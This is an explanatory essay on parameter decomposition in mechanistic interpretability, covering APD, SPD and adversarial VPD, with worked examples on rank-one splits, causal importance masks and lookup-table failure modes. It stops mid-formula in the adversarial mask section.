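# Parameter decomposition as a test of whether neural networks compute with few mechanisms

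## What the test asks and the background it needs

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn. Researchers write a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a sum of many simple parts. They then measure how few of those parts are needed to reproduce the network's output on each input.

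*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tested it on toy networks whose inner workings were already known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which needs less compute and is more robust. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) added adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

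All of this work rests on the hypothesis that, on any one input, a network uses only a small part of the machinery it has learned, and that this part divides into simple pieces that the network reuses on other inputs. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores, in one place in its weights, the fact that the sky is blue. That place may be a pattern spread over many neurons in several layers. Changing the pattern changes the output on inputs where the fact matters, but on every other input one could delete the pattern without changing the output. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation, like this one, that the network uses on some inputs and not on others.

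There is some reason to expect language models to work this way. Goodfire, the company behind the VPD paper, points out in its plain-language *Paper Summary* that these models contain a great deal of unrelated material, most of which is of little use for a prompt about French geography. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues assume, without arguing for it at length, that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all by the same amount. Testing this premise requires decomposing a real network and counting how many parts each input needs.

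### Weights, activations and rank-one matrices

A network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Goodfire's post *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which presents SPD to a wider audience, compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to its runtime variables.

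Most of the network's weights are in matrices, each of which maps an input vector to an output vector. The network applies a simple nonlinear function between matrices, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one. It is the product of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v*. It takes the dot product of its input with *v* and returns *u* multiplied by the result. In the field's shorthand, it reads one direction and writes one direction. Any matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices. SPD and VPD use rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices as their basic parts, called subcomponents. Several subcomponents may belong to one parameter component, a vector in the space of all the network's weights that should correspond to one mechanism.

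The difficulty is that a matrix splits into rank-one pieces in endlessly many ways. Here is a small one, split by coordinates:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

One piece reads the first input coordinate and writes (2, 1); the other reads the second coordinate and writes (1, 2). The same matrix also splits by sum and difference:

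$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now one piece reads the sum of the two coordinates and writes along (1, 1), and the other reads their difference and writes along (1, −1). Both splits are exact, and there is no basis in the four numbers of *W* for choosing between them.

Which split needs fewer pieces depends on the inputs. Suppose the network only ever feeds *W* the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the coordinate split, each input needs one piece, because the other outputs zero. Under the sum-and-difference split, each input needs both. For example, (1, 0) gives (1.5, 1.5) plus (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the correct (2, 1). If the network instead feeds *W* the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum-and-difference split needs only one piece per input, while the coordinate split needs both. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao,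 Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that the weights alone do not specify which parts correspond to mechanisms that the model uses on the activations it meets. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for the split that leaves the most parts inactive on the data.

Idle parts need not read exactly zero, which matters because of superposition. A network in superposition uses more features or computations than it has dimensions or neurons, which works only because few of them are active at once. For example, three signals can share a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and a later matrix can read along all three. When only the first signal is on, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, which a ReLU sets to zero. With two signals on, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both signals come through at half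 strength. With all three on, the signals cancel and every reading is zero.

The reading matrix in this example has rank two, but it splits naturally into three pieces, one per signal. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to factorise a matrix, gives only as many pieces as the rank, so it would miss the third. SPD and VPD allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns so that they can represent splits like this one.

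Ablating a part means removing it from the weights and running the network again. A part can also be partially removed by multiplying it by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. In the same example, when only the first signal is on, the pieces for the other two contribute −0.5 each. They contribute −0.25 each if halfway removed and 0 if fully removed. After the ReLU, the result is zero in every case. So a part can react to an input and still be unnecessary on it, because a later step discards its contribution. A part's importance depends on its effect on the final output. SPD and VPD train an auxiliary network to predict that effect as a causal importance between 0 (removable) and 1 (indispensable).

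### Few at a time and few in all

"Few mechanisms" can mean a low active count or a low total count. The active count is the number of subcomponents a network needs at one token, which is the word or word fragment a language model processes at one position. The total count is the number it uses anywhere in the data.

A network could do well on the active count and badly on the total. For example, it might memorise a million unrelated facts and store each in its own mechanism. Any prompt would need only one or two of these facts, plus some general machinery, so the active count would be tiny while the total exceeded a million. Conversely, a network might have fifty mechanisms and use all of them for every output, which would give it a small total but no sparsity.

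The number of subcomponents active for one output determines how long an explanation of that output must be, and the total number determines how long an explanation of the whole network must be. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an average token needed 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, or about 2 percent. The percentage tends to get more attention than it deserves, because if a network learned another million rarely used facts, the percentage would fall sharply without making any single output easier to explain.

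Theory gives little indication of what total to expect. Braun and colleagues note that a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters. For the VPD model, excluding the tables that translate between words and vectors, that limit is about 28 million, which is too high to narrow the range much. The limit also applies to mechanisms rather than subcomponents, and one mechanism may consist of several subcomponents.

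Both counts also depend on what one accepts as a part. Treating the entire network as a single part makes both counts one but explains nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subtler cheat. Each input in the training data gets its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as needed only there. A final component, never marked as needed, makes up the difference so that all the components sum to the original weights. The active count is again one, but the total count is the size of the dataset, and the components amount to a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network.

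A huge total can therefore arise because the network really does hold a million facts or because the method has written a lookup table. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) briefly lists the requirements that separate the two cases. One is that the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, not just all together. A lookup table fails this requirement because leaving a few of the supposedly idle entries switched on corrupts the output.

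### Why weights and not activations

Before 2025, the most popular way to take a network apart was to decompose its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, which researchers call features and try to label, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a network layer, trained to imitate the layer's output from its input. Researchers learned a good deal about what networks represent by using these tools, but the tools are seriously flawed for counting mechanisms because the count depends on the size of the dictionary.

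Training a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model produces more and finer features. Goodfire describes the result as a series of pictures at different resolutions that does not converge on one true decomposition. Braun and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment about a layer that only applies one linear map to a space of *d* dimensions. Although the layer performs a single operation, a transcoder can always lower its training loss by adding more specialised entries, each for a narrower set of inputs. A decomposition of the weights should produce only one part, of rank *d*.

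Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the APD, SPD and VPD papers, made the same point using pictures of cats in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. Someone who studies activations closely enough can find separate clusters for cats in different postures, but the network may not use that distinction. If it treats them all as cats, the extra features describe the dataset.

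This stems from the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Braun and colleagues consider three candidates. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat or car" qualifies as well as "cat" does. If it must be a property that humans can interpret, the definition excludes concepts that humans do not yet have. If it is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, the contents of one network are defined by reference to another. They suggest finding the mechanisms first, then defining a feature as whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. This is tidy, but the definition of a feature then depends entirely on the definition of a mechanism.

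A transcoder is also usually much wider than the layer it imitates and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the original layer could not. It may match the layer's outputs through a different computation. Bushnaq and colleagues say this makes it hard to turn findings about the replacement into precise edits of the real weights, and hard to predict how the network will behave on data unlike the data studied. Any combination of parameter components, by contrast, is a set of weights that one can load into the original architecture and run.

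The case for decomposing weights is good, but it needs more qualification than it first received. Braun and colleagues argued that a weight decomposition cannot keep splitting parts, because the parts have to sum to the original weights. But the lookup table satisfies that condition and can still be split without limit, so the condition is not enough to prevent endless splitting. Weight and activation decomposition also overlap more than they appear to. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition under their formulation, and they also use activations to help choose among the possible splits. According to the show notes for Sharkey's interview, no decomposition of either kind is objectively right, since each divides a continuous object into discrete pieces.

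### What would count against the hypothesis

The result would be negative if most inputs needed most of the network's parts. Training a decomposition means discarding as many parts as possible on each input while preserving the output. In a network without modular structure, either nearly all the parts would stay active, or the output would drift from the original as soon as fewer parts were active. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that nobody could separate such a network into functional units.

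The matrix *W* is a small example of this. Suppose its inputs point in every direction equally often, and later layers use all of its output. Then nearly every input needs both pieces of the coordinate split, and the same is true of any other split into two. We could still call the whole matrix a single part of rank two, and for one small matrix that may well be the correct description (it is the linear map of the thought experiment above). But if the same thing happened throughout a large network, the parts would just be the network's matrices, and the decomposition would add nothing.

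A high count of active components would not by itself show that a network computes with many mechanisms, because the method may have missed a decomposition that uses fewer. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they reported that APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings. A high count on a language model is therefore evidence against the model's modularity only to the extent that the same method succeeds on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know.

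Low counts also need careful interpretation, because the hypothesis sets no threshold for "few" and subcomponents vary in how much they affect the output. Researchers can remove more of them if they accept a less accurate copy of the original output. An active count of 205 or 20 therefore means little without knowing how closely the reduced network reproduces that output and which removals were tested.

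## Setting the criteria: attribution-based decomposition

Counting the parts of a network requires a rule for what qualifies as a part. Braun and colleagues based their rule for attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. APD has three criteria. The components must sum to the network's weights (weight faithfulness). As few components as possible must be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input (minimality). Each component must use as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

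### What each criterion rules out

Without weight faithfulness, any network at all would pass. Take a single weight matrix *W* and an input vector *x*. The matrix

$$\frac{(Wx)\,x^\top}{x^\top x}$$

has rank one and turns *x* into exactly *Wx*. Anyone can write down one such matrix for each input in a dataset, and every input then needs a single part of the simplest kind. In general these matrices do not add up to *W*, and they say nothing about how *W* is organised.

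Without minimality, each weight could be its own component. These components sum exactly to the network and each has rank one, but processing a typical input requires almost all of them. Braun and colleagues give the milder example of a neuron-by-neuron description, which is accurate but needlessly long.

Without the simplicity criterion, the whole network would satisfy the other criteria as a single component, active on every input. In *41*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey about a less obvious case, in which each layer is one component. Sharkey replied that this would be the right answer only for unusual data that kept every ReLU switched on, making the network a chain of linear maps. If instead half of each layer handles one type of input and the other half handles another, splitting each layer of a three-layer network in two gives six components. Any input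 still needs three components, but each has half the rank of a full layer.

All three criteria together still admit the lookup table, because the simplicity criterion covers only active components and so charges nothing for the remainder. Braun and colleagues therefore define inactivity strictly. Let *f*(*x*, *θ*) be the network's output on input *x* with weights *θ*, let *θ*\* be the original weights, and let *P*₁ to *P*_C be the components. Let *s*_c(*x*) be 1 if component *c* is active on *x* and 0 if it is not. Then the components must satisfy

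$$f\Big(x,\ \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c P_c\Big)\approx f(x,\theta^*)\quad\text{for every choice of } m_c \text{ between } s_c(x) \text{ and } 1.$$

Active components keep a mask of 1, while inactive ones can take any combination of masks between 0 and 1. This requirement is called mechanistic faithfulness, and the lookup table does not meet it.

Weight faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness together assume that mechanisms combine by addition in weight space. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and treat whether it holds for realistic networks as an empirical question. If a network had few mechanisms but combined them in some other way, researchers using these methods would probably find many active parts or get a poor reconstruction, and could mistake either result for a lack of modularity.

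### Description length per input

The appendix to the APD paper turns minimality and simplicity into a single cost in bits. Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix in one layer. To describe what the network did on an input, one lists how much each component contributed, using *α* bits per number. Listing all *C* contributions takes *Cα* bits. If only *n* of them are nonzero, one can list just those, each with an index that identifies the component. An index takes log₂ *C* bits, so the cost is

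$$n\,(\alpha+\log_2 C).$$

With 1,024 components and 8 bits per contribution, the full list takes 8,192 bits, whereas a list of ten active components takes 180.

Now suppose that two of the rank-one pieces are always active together. Listed separately, they cost 36 bits. Merged into one component of rank two, they still need two contributions but only one index, which makes 26 bits. Allowing such mergers gives the general formula:

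$$L_{\mathrm{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

Here *A*_c(*x*) is the contribution of component *c* to the output, and the double bars with subscript 0 give 1 if that contribution is nonzero and 0 otherwise. *P*_{c,l} is the part of component *c* in weight matrix *l*. The first term in the brackets accounts for naming an active component, and the second accounts for its complexity.

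A little algebra shows when merging pays. Suppose two rank-one pieces are active together on a fraction *q* of inputs, and exactly one of them is active on a further fraction *r*. Kept apart, they cost (2*q* + *r*)(log₂ *C* + *α*) bits per input on average. Merged, they cost (*q* + *r*)(log₂ *C* + 2*α*). If we ignore the tiny change in *C*, merging is cheaper when

$$q\,\log_2 C > r\,\alpha.$$

In the numerical example, that means *q* must exceed 0.8*r*. Raising *α* makes mergers rarer, until every component has rank one, while setting it to zero merges everything into the original network. Braun and colleagues describe *α* as a control on the resolution of the decomposition. Because someone has to choose *α*, the description-length principle does not determine one correct number of mechanisms.

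If *r* is zero, the two pieces merge whatever the value of *α*. Filan raised this possibility with the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer both work whenever the car is on. An analyst who only saw the car on the road would count them as one mechanism, although a mechanic could test each separately. Sharkey agreed that one has to look at all the cases in which one mechanism might be active without the other. The number of components found therefore depends on the dataset, and a narrow dataset can make it too low.

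The formula also barely penalises a large total number of components. Doubling the number from 1,024 to 2,048 adds one bit for each active component, and the ranks of inactive components add nothing. Filan asked why using components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another is as good as using the same three on both. Sharkey said that a small total is also desirable, and that he expected training over many inputs to favour sharing. When pressed on how, he accepted Filan's explanation that if both inputs use the same machinery, training pulls both sets of components towards it and they merge. That is plausible, but it relies on the shared machinery existing, and nothing in the objective directly rewards a low total.

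### Replacing bits with something trainable

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts parameters in small steps based on how each change would affect the loss. The number of active components and the rank of a matrix can't guide these steps because they jump between whole numbers, so APD uses smoother quantities instead.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its independent directions. APD replaces this count with the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power *p* of at most 1. (The related matrix norm is the Schatten norm.) For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 and a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 both have a penalty of 2 at *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.9, a value that Braun and colleagues used in several experiments, the penalties are 2 and about 1.87,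 which favours the rank-one matrix.

Computing singular values for every component at every step would be slow. Braun and colleagues instead store each component's matrices as sums of rank-one pieces,

$$P_{c,l}=\sum_m U_{c,l,m}V_{c,l,m}^\top,$$

where *m* numbers the pieces, and use the product of the lengths of the vectors *U* and *V* in place of each singular value. Training then tends to align these vectors with the true singular directions.

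The substitution for the active count is cruder. The researcher picks a number *k* in advance, and training makes the output as accurate as possible with an average of *k* active components per input.

### One training step

The components start out random, so at first their sum has nothing to do with the network. Each training step begins by running the original network on a batch of inputs and estimating how much each component contributes to the output. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a very small change in each weight:

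$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla f_o\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

The network has *d* outputs, numbered by *o*, and ∇*f*_o is the gradient of output *o* at the original weights, with one entry per weight. The dot product multiplies each entry by the component's value for the same weight and adds up the results. This sum is a linear estimate of how much removing all of component *c* would change output *o*. Squaring these estimates, averaging over outputs and taking the square root gives the attribution, a single number for each component and input.

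The algorithm then ranks the attributions across the whole batch of *B* inputs and keeps the largest *kB*. The average number kept per input is therefore *k*, though some inputs may have more kept than others. In the smallest superposition experiment, for example, Braun and colleagues set *k* to 0.211 with 2,048 inputs per batch, so the algorithm kept 432 attributions. An average below one makes sense there because most of the inputs were blank.

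For each input, the components that won a place have *s*_c(*x*) = 1 and the rest have 0. Adding up the winners gives a reduced set of weights:

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\,P_c$$

The network runs a second time with these weights, and the algorithm computes three losses:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\Big\lVert\,\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c\,\Big\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big)$$

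$$L_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c\,:\,s_c(x)=1}\ \sum_{l}\sum_{m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

The first loss adds up the squared mismatches over all the weights. The third runs over the active components only. *D* is a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the mean squared error, and *λ*_{c,l,m} is singular value *m* of component *c* in matrix *l*. The total loss is

$$L(x)=L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta L_{\text{minimality}}(x)+\alpha L_{\text{simplicity}}(x),$$

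where *β* and *α* are now weights that the researcher tunes. The name of the minimality loss is slightly misleading, since it measures reconstruction error at a given number of active components and not the number itself.

A gradient step then adjusts the components to lower the total. The components used in the second run become better at reproducing the output, which should raise their attributions on similar inputs later. Braun and colleagues repeated this cycle between 10,000 and 200,000 times, depending on the network.

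In some experiments they also trained the reduced network to match the original's activations after the hidden layers' nonlinearities, because its components might otherwise produce the right output through different computations. Matching activations everywhere would be too strict, because a good decomposition need not copy the interference that superposition produces before each nonlinearity. They left open how to balance these concerns in a principled way.

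### Why APD stayed with toy networks

APD recovered the intended components in several toy networks, with some errors, but it required too much memory and computation, and its training was too unstable, for use on much larger networks. Each component may spread over the entire network, so it has to be as long as the full weight vector, and 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. If the number of mechanisms grew in proportion to the number of weights, memory would grow with the square of the network's size. Attribution adds more computation because it takes one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, for every output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Components of limited rank would save memory, and Apollo Research, where APD was developed, noted in its summary that restricting the rank also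 tended to make training more stable.

Choosing *k* was harder. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values that produced the right mechanisms, which they could do only because they already knew the mechanisms. One of their toy networks computes 100 functions, each needed on 1 percent of inputs, so an input needs one function on average. When *k* is set to 1 to match that average, some batches by chance need more active components than *k* allows, and training packs two functions into one component. Setting *k* to 1.28 almost always allowed enough active components, but batches that needed fewer still had to use the full number, and some functions ended up spread over several components. Braun and colleagues found that they could largely avoid both faults by limiting each component to rank one in each layer.

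The hard cut-off at *k* also makes training unstable. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that learning signals reach only the selected components. If a component is wrongly left out for an input, the reconstruction error on that input does not correct it.

Braun and colleagues also had to choose the loss weights, and they set the one on simplicity to 0.7 for the smallest superposition model and 20 for a larger one. They report that these weights strongly affected the outcome, that *k* mattered somewhat less, and that batch size, the number of steps and the exact power *p* made little difference. They had less trouble with larger toy networks and suspected that interference in very small spaces caused some of the difficulty.

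Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and removing a component is a large one. The standard example is attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier positions in its text. Suppose there are only two positions, and a component raises the score of one 10 points above that of the other. The usual formula, the softmax, gives the higher-scoring position 99.995 percent of the weight. A small change to its score barely affects that weight, so extrapolating from the gradient suggests that removing the component would shift the weight by about 0.05 percentage points. Removing it would actually make the two scores equal and reduce the weight to 50 percent, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about a thousand. The algorithm could therefore select a component that matters far less and train it to do the work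 of the one it should have selected.

The components also tend to come out too small. In the superposition models they were 6 to 11 percent shorter than the weights they should have matched. The rank penalty may explain this. Halving a rank-one matrix leaves its rank at one, but at *p* = 0.9 it cuts the penalty by 46 percent, so training can lower the loss by shrinking components that already point in the right direction. Bushnaq and colleagues note that other components must then make up the missing weight, so the simplicity loss conflicts with the faithfulness loss. Braun and colleagues suspected a trade-off between simplicity and reconstruction, and traced much of the shrinkage in the 100-function network to the surplus places.

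Adding up ranks over layers also means that a network may be penalized more for spreading a computation across several layers than for carrying out essentially the same computation in one. Braun and colleagues wanted components to follow the learned algorithm rather than the architecture, and they concede that APD falls somewhat short of this.

### Does minimising a count bias the result?

The procedure is designed to use as few parts as possible, but according to the paper, other terms in the loss counteract that pressure, so it isn't bound to report that a network uses few. If training removes a component that the output depends on, reconstruction error rises. Sharkey told Filan that demanding a very low error lets the method remove fewer components, even when the components are perfect. Weight faithfulness also prevents the method from discarding inconvenient weights altogether.

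This answer is good in principle. If a decomposition has few active parts and meets every requirement, it proves that a short description of the network exists, however hard someone searched for it. A biased search is therefore acceptable if the checks are strict. Their strictness depends partly on how much error one accepts, and Sharkey doubted that the description-length principle could determine the right amount. He expected a curve of trade-offs between error, simplicity and the number of active parts, rather than a single best point.

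In APD, the researcher sets the number of active components by choosing *k*, so the experiment's finding is the error at that number, not the number itself. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the attributions directly, which would have let training determine the number, but this worked less well for reasons they could not identify. A low *k* packs several functions into each component, which keeps the count small but makes the components more complex, so the count has to be read alongside their ranks. A poorly chosen *k* can also inflate the total number of components. Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that APD had split one matrix in the 100-function network into about 100 parts when it should have remained a single component of rank 50.

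It is also unclear what a correct count of mechanisms would be. Filan asked whether APD finds a true decomposition or only the neatest one available, and Sharkey was undecided. Sharkey said that even the designer of a toy network may prefer the intended explanation only because the alternatives use more parts or more complicated ones. On that view, the claim that a network computes with few mechanisms means that its shortest adequate description is short.

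The more serious gap is that, during training, the second run always removes every inactive component completely. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay the same for any combination of full and partial removals, such as removing only half of the inactive components or reducing one by 30 percent. Testing every combination would be impossible, so Braun and colleagues used gradient attributions to indicate whether the requirement roughly held. SPD replaces those attributions with trained causal importances, and tests them by removing parts in random amounts.

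## Training a decomposition by random and adversarial removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) starts from much smaller parts than APD. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$, where *l* numbers the matrices, as a sum of *C* rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Subcomponent *c* reads along the vector *V* and writes along the vector *U*, so storing it takes little memory. The largest matrices in the VPD language model are 768 by 3,072, with 2.4 million weights each, while a rank-one subcomponent of one takes 3,840 numbers. The 38,912 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues gave this model total about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the weights they decompose but a tiny fraction of what APD would have needed.

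*C* may exceed the number of rows or columns, to allow for superposition. Because the parts are small, a mechanism that has higher rank or runs through several matrices is split into several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks of the SPD paper.

### Learning which subcomponents an input needs

SPD trains a function to predict how far each input needs each subcomponent. Let $a^l(x)$ be the activations that enter matrix *l* on input *x*. The dot product of these activations with *V* measures how strongly the subcomponent responds, and a tiny network $\gamma$, one per subcomponent, turns that single number into a causal importance:

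$$h_c^l(x)=V_c^l\cdot a^l(x),\qquad g_c^l(x)=\sigma_H\big(\gamma_c^l(h_c^l(x))\big)$$

In most of the toy experiments, $\gamma$ had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The function $\sigma_H$ limits its output to between 0 and 1, so an importance can be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

An importance of 0.3 means that one can shrink the subcomponent to 30 percent of its size, or to anything between that and full size, without changing the network's output. The importance is thus a lower limit for the mask. SPD draws the mask itself at random from the permitted range:

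$$m_c^l=g_c^l(x)+\big(1-g_c^l(x)\big)\,r_c^l,\qquad r_c^l\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

With *g* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.9.

A training step begins with a run of the original network on a batch of inputs. The algorithm records the outputs and the activations before each matrix, computes all the importances, draws one random number per subcomponent and input, and builds a masked copy of every matrix:

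$$W'^{\,l}(x,r)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}m_c^l\,U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

It then runs the network again with these matrices and computes the losses:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\lVert W^l-\sum_c U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top\Big\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{stochastic}}(x)=D\big(f(x\,|\,W'(x,r)),\ f(x\,|\,W)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{importance}}(x)=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\big|g_c^l(x)\big|^p$$

*N* is the number of weights, and *p* is an exponent that the user picks. For a language model, *D* is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. Because random masks on every matrix at once make for a noisy signal, SPD adds a layerwise version of the reconstruction loss, with masks on one matrix at a time and the original weights elsewhere. The total is

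$$L_{\text{SPD}}=L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1L_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3L_{\text{importance}}.$$

If training used only the reconstruction losses, every importance could be 1, because a network with nothing removed gives the same output as the original. The importance loss pushes every importance towards 0. Training settles where lowering the importances further would increase the reconstruction losses by more than it reduces the importance loss.

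This avoids several of APD's problems. Researchers don't have to choose the number of active parts in advance. Gradients also reach parts that the algorithm wrongly labels inactive, because a mask drawn between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0. And the subcomponents don't shrink, because the penalty applies to the importances, not to the lengths of *U* and *V*. An importance of 0.95 only allows the mask to reduce a subcomponent by up to 5 percent.

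*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) still uses gradients. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe the method, it computes, for each input, the gradient of a loss between the network's output and a baseline output. Each gradient is a vector in weight space, and the method looks for a set of low-rank directions that can reconstruct every gradient using only a few directions at a time. The result resembles SPD's in that few directions are in use on any one input. But the method reconstructs the network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights, so a saturated attention score, like the one that misled APD's attributions, would hardly show up. A low count of active directions also wouldn't establish that the network could do without everything else, which SPD tests by removing it.

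### Why removal has to work in every combination

Random masks complicate training, but they avoid a problem with APD's simpler method of removing every idle subcomponent completely and comparing outputs. A network with a single weight is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the weight is 1, so the output equals the input, and it is split into three parts, 1 + 5 − 5. The first part has an importance of 1, and the other two are idle, with an importance of 0. On an input of 1, the output is correctly 1 whether both idle parts are removed or both are kept. But removing only the −5 gives 6, and removing only the 5 gives −4. A test that always removes the idle parts together would show no error.

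With random masks the output is 1 + 5(*m*₂ − *m*₃), which is correct on average but has a mean squared error of 25/6, or about 4.2. Training can eliminate this error by raising both importances to 1, which triples the active count, or by shrinking the pair. If the two parts have sizes *a* and −*a*, the error is *a*²/6, so the gradient drives *a* towards zero and leaves the single part of size 1. The importance loss is lower in this case because only one part needs to be active. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues state the general rule that if two components can be removed together but not singly, both count as important.

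A mechanism cut into many narrow pieces has the same structure as a cancelling pair. Suppose the one-weight network has six inputs in its dataset. The sensible description is one part of size 1, active on all six. A lookup table has six parts of size 1, each marked as important only on its own input, and a remainder of −5 so that the sum is still 1. On any input, the part in use, the five idle copies and the remainder again give 1 + 5 − 5. Both descriptions have one active part per input, but the lookup table has seven parts in total instead of one.

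Random removal exposes the lookup table. On an input of 1, the five copies and the remainder together produce a mean squared error of 2.5. For *n* narrow pieces the error is *n*(*n* − 1)/12, or 825 for a hundred pieces, so the added error soon far outweighs any possible gain from cutting more finely. Marking every part as important would remove the error, but seven parts would then be active on each input when one would be enough.

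Training could also cut the weight into two halves of 0.5, which need no remainder. Every input then needs both halves, so the importance loss doubles. The usual penalty in a sparse autoencoder instead acts on the size of an activation. With an exponent of 2, one activation of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while two of size 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, so splitting reduces the penalty. SPD's importances stay near 1 after a split, however small the pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues could use exponents above 1, which make training easier.

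None of this penalizes parts just for being narrow. When two inputs point in perpendicular directions, each can legitimately have its own part without penalty, because each part responds with zero to the other input. But a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A later ReLU can extend this limit by discarding interference, but a lookup table over a large dataset will still run into overlaps.

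The requirement also determines whether one can add explanations together. Suppose the parts in a set *S*₁ suffice for input *x*₁ and those in *S*₂ suffice for *x*₂. If idle parts are harmless in every combination, then the union of the two sets must work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}P_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)$$

and likewise for *x*₂. In the lookup table, the union of two entries gives a weight of 2, which is wrong on both inputs. A total count makes sense only when the union works, because otherwise the lists for single inputs do not combine into one inventory of the network. The same property matters to anyone who wants to edit a model, for example by removing the subcomponents that it needs only for biology and leaving the rest of its behaviour intact.

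Causal importance measures what suffices for the output, which may be less than what the network does. One reason is that networks can have spare capacity. Say two parts each contribute 1 to a sum, and a later step caps that sum at 1. The network can lose either part but not both, so one of them must have importance 1, and the importance loss will tend to push the other to 0. The active count is then one, although both parts contributed to the sum. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related point about self-repair, in which a network compensates for the loss of a part it normally uses.

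In another respect, VPD's test is stricter than the definition of a mechanism requires, because each subcomponent has its own mask and VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training. If the 5 and the −5 had shared a mask, they would have cancelled at every mask value and passed the test. The test may therefore keep some subcomponents active that a grouped version could drop. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice.

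### Searching for the most damaging masks

Random masks test the average error, which can be small even when a few combinations of removals cause large errors. For example, suppose that of 100 idle subcomponents, 50 each add 0.1 to some output and 50 each subtract 0.1. With random masks, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. Removing exactly the 50 negative ones gives an error of 5, but random sampling will practically never select that combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to apply training with random masks alone to language models, they found several pathologies that they had not seen in toy networks, and concluded that they had underrated the importance of the worst case.

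Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore adds a search for bad masks. It treats the numbers *r* as adjustable, computes how the reconstruction error would change with each of them, and moves them in the direction that increases the error. After each move it clips them back to the range from 0 to 1. The loss that this search tries to reach is

$$L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\,|\,W'(x_b,r)),\ f(x_b\,|\,W)\big),$$

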